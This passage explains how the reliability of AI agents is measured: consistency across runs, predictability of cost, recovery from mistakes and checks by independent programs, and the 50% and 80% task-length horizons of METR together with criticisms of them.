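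The same success rate can also be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent runs, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds needs the second, because it can't choose among several attempts after a refund has been issued.

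Five runs are few for estimating consistency. For an agent with a true success rate p and K runs, the average score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The extra term comes from chance. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average instead of zero, and one with a true success rate of 80% would score 0.49 instead of 0.36. The low reported scores are therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

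The formula exp(−CV) measures how consistent an agent's use of resources is, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over resources such as time and money. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is 0.61. An unpredictable bill may matter little to a researcher but a lot to a company that runs the agent a million times.

### Will better agents become reliable anyway?

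Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argued that consistency appears by itself once a model masters a task. This must hold as the success rate approaches 100%, because an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.81 at a 95% success rate but only 0.16 at 70%, so agents that succeed 70% of the time can range from very erratic to perfectly consistent.

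Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about perfect accuracy but think it has little practical use, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Their argument is persuasive for tasks like those in GAIA. For a simple task that an agent already completes 99% of the time, a user can infer most of what they need to know about consistency from accuracy, but nothing about how serious the remaining failures are.

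The evidence also has limits. The τ-bench scores come from 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4% of a score. The researchers set the randomness of the models' answers to zero where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent. They also used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. The two scaffolds differed, which is itself a form of per-task tuning. An agent needs no retraining for customer service, but somebody still has to choose its tools, write its rules and connect it to the airline's database.

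How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the user's mix of tasks and on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful to a programmer who reviews every change. If it handles customers' bookings without review, one customer in ten gets a bad result.

### Recovering from mistakes

An agent can become much more reliable by correcting its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. The calculation for 100 steps assumed that mistakes were permanent. If the agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps would leave an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing the task would rise from 37% to about 90%.

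*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats recoverability as a separate dimension for this reason. It recommends measuring the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and how often the system can return to its earlier state. Suppose an airline's agent handles 60 refunds an hour and a fault makes it get every one wrong. Staff would have five refunds to correct if they stopped it after five minutes and 120 if they stopped it after two hours, but the agent's accuracy on a benchmark would be the same in both cases.

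Some actions, such as sending a message or making private data public, can't be reversed. The review therefore recommends an independent program that checks each action before it takes effect and that the agent can't switch off. Depending on the risk, the program can record the action, ask a person to approve it, or block it. The review also treats a system as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person, though most benchmarks would score this as a failure.

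A second agent can check the first, but the benefit may be small if both use the same model. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. Together they would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they always missed the same errors. The review warns against multiplying failure rates unless researchers have shown that the failures are independent.

These measures concern the whole deployment. A hospital and a bank could use the same model but differ greatly in their ability to recover, depending on their logs, permissions and staff. Those factors aren't part of the predictive distribution, so general reliability as the Plex paper uses the term can't guarantee recovery.

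### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

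To estimate a horizon, METR first times people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can take the form

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t = h, the probability is one half. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which in this formula are

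h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b)

The 4 appears because an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be three hours if b = 1 and 45 minutes if b = 0.5. For 99% success, the 4 becomes 99, and even with the steeper curve (b = 1) the horizon would be about seven minutes. These slopes are only examples, but they show how a model that seems able to do more than a day's work can be dependable only on short jobs.

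METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). By May, METR's chart had reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate "does not address reliable performance". He noted that the chart for 80% success had the same general shape but much lower values, and that the existing tasks were still hard enough to test models at 80% or 95%. The criticism is fair if people read the 50% horizon as the length of task they can safely delegate. The 50% horizon is still a useful measure of progress, because a success rate near 50% is easier to estimate than the rate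 of a rare failure.

The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. It isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, since both come from the same two-parameter curve (METR, 2026). If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse on short tasks. A formula that fits the two ends separately would avoid this.

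Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The fit showed that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became harder with length. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A model can have a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of three minutes, even though tasks of those lengths differ very little in difficulty.

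Time horizons also don't measure consistency. A 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks could mean that an agent always completes the same half of them, or that it completes each one half the time. Only in the first case can a company choose suitable work for the agent in advance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 update in which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a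 poor guide to performance on work that needs judgement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from the same month, Naam finds a similar pattern in company data. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks, he reports, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Some of the gap may exist because employees give agents harder work as the agents improve, while a benchmark's tasks stay the same.
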